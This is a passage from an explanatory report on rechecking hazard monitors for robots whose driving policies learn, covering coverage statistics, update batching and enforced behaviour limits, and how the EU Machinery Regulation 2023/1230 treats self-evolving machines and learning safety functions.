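Old recordings of hazards are useful for checking a changed monitor, but they cannot show whether a changed robot gets into new kinds of trouble. That requires new runs with the new policy, as does the fallback check.

Coverage becomes harder to measure as the robot improves, because hazards become rarer. With 100 hazards and a coverage of 76%, the margin of error is about eight percentage points. At one hazard per 100 trips, collecting 100 hazards takes 10,000 trips, or 20,000 if an update halves the hazard rate. A simulator makes this many trips practical, provided that it includes the situations the monitor handles badly.

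Engineers can't repeat all these checks after every small adjustment, so how the robot learns matters. If it collects data at work but trains elsewhere, they can release updates in batches and check each batch before it reaches the fleet. They can also keep the previous version in case a check fails. If the robot changes its policy while it works, they can't check each change before it takes effect. They have to approve a range of behaviour in advance, such as a top speed and a region of movement, and enforce it from outside the policy. Within that range, the stopping distance stays valid, but coverage can still drift, so they need to sample it regularly.

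### EU rules on machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from January 2027, distinguishes between a machine that learns and a safety function that learns. For a machine with "self-evolving behaviour", it requires that:

- the manufacturer's risk assessment covers hazards from the intended evolution of the behaviour, as far as they are foreseeable when the machine goes on sale
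- the control system keeps the machine within its defined task and movement space
- people can correct the machine at any time to keep it safe
- the ban on hazardous changes to safety settings, mentioned earlier, covers operators as well as the machine, even during a learning phase.

The manufacturer must also make it possible to record the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems and keep the data for a year. A log of safety software versions must cover five years after each upload. Such records would help investigators identify which version of a monitor was running at the time of an accident.

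The legal scholar Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, reads these provisions as limiting self-learning to prevent unauthorised or unexpected behaviour. The provisions do not explicitly mention a monitor that becomes less effective as the robot improves. But since Terrosi and colleagues have shown that this can happen, a manufacturer would find it hard to argue that the hazard was unforeseeable. The initial risk assessment is especially important because the Regulation's definition of a "substantial modification" covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan. A planned learning update falls outside that definition, even if it increases a risk.

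The rules are stricter when the safety function learns. Part A of Annex I covers safety components that learn and machines with learning safety systems built in. Everything in Part A must be assessed by a third party, according to the European Parliament's summary. For a built-in system, the assessment covers only that system, not the whole machine. Part B covers more conventional safety equipment, including devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. Only Part B products can avoid outside assessment by following approved standards, according to draft minutes of the Machinery Expert Group (2026).

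A fetching robot with a learned driving policy and a fixed laser monitor would therefore not fall under Part A just because it learns. The robot would probably fall under Part A if its monitor refined itself as EvoEye does.

A neural network that stops learning before it goes on sale is a harder case, because the Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that the system's capability matters, not only when it learns, so a model with fixed parameters may qualify as self-evolving. Intertek has a commercial interest in this broad reading, which would create more work for testing companies. A narrow reading that covered only systems that keep learning in use would exempt most learned monitors, because few AI systems in use keep changing their parameters.

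The AI requirements that the European Union will add to the Regulation by August 2028 must reflect the AI Act's articles on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. Of these, monitoring after sale comes closest to a recheck after learning. IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* adds that the EU plans to request separate standards for machinery with AI.

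Existing standards may help less. *Machinery Expert Group (MEG)* (2026), a report by CECE, the European association of construction equipment makers, describes a review for gaps in the standards on AI-based safety functions and autonomous behaviour. Where the review finds a gap, the EU will recognise the standard only with restrictions, and manufacturers will have to show another way that they meet the missing requirement.
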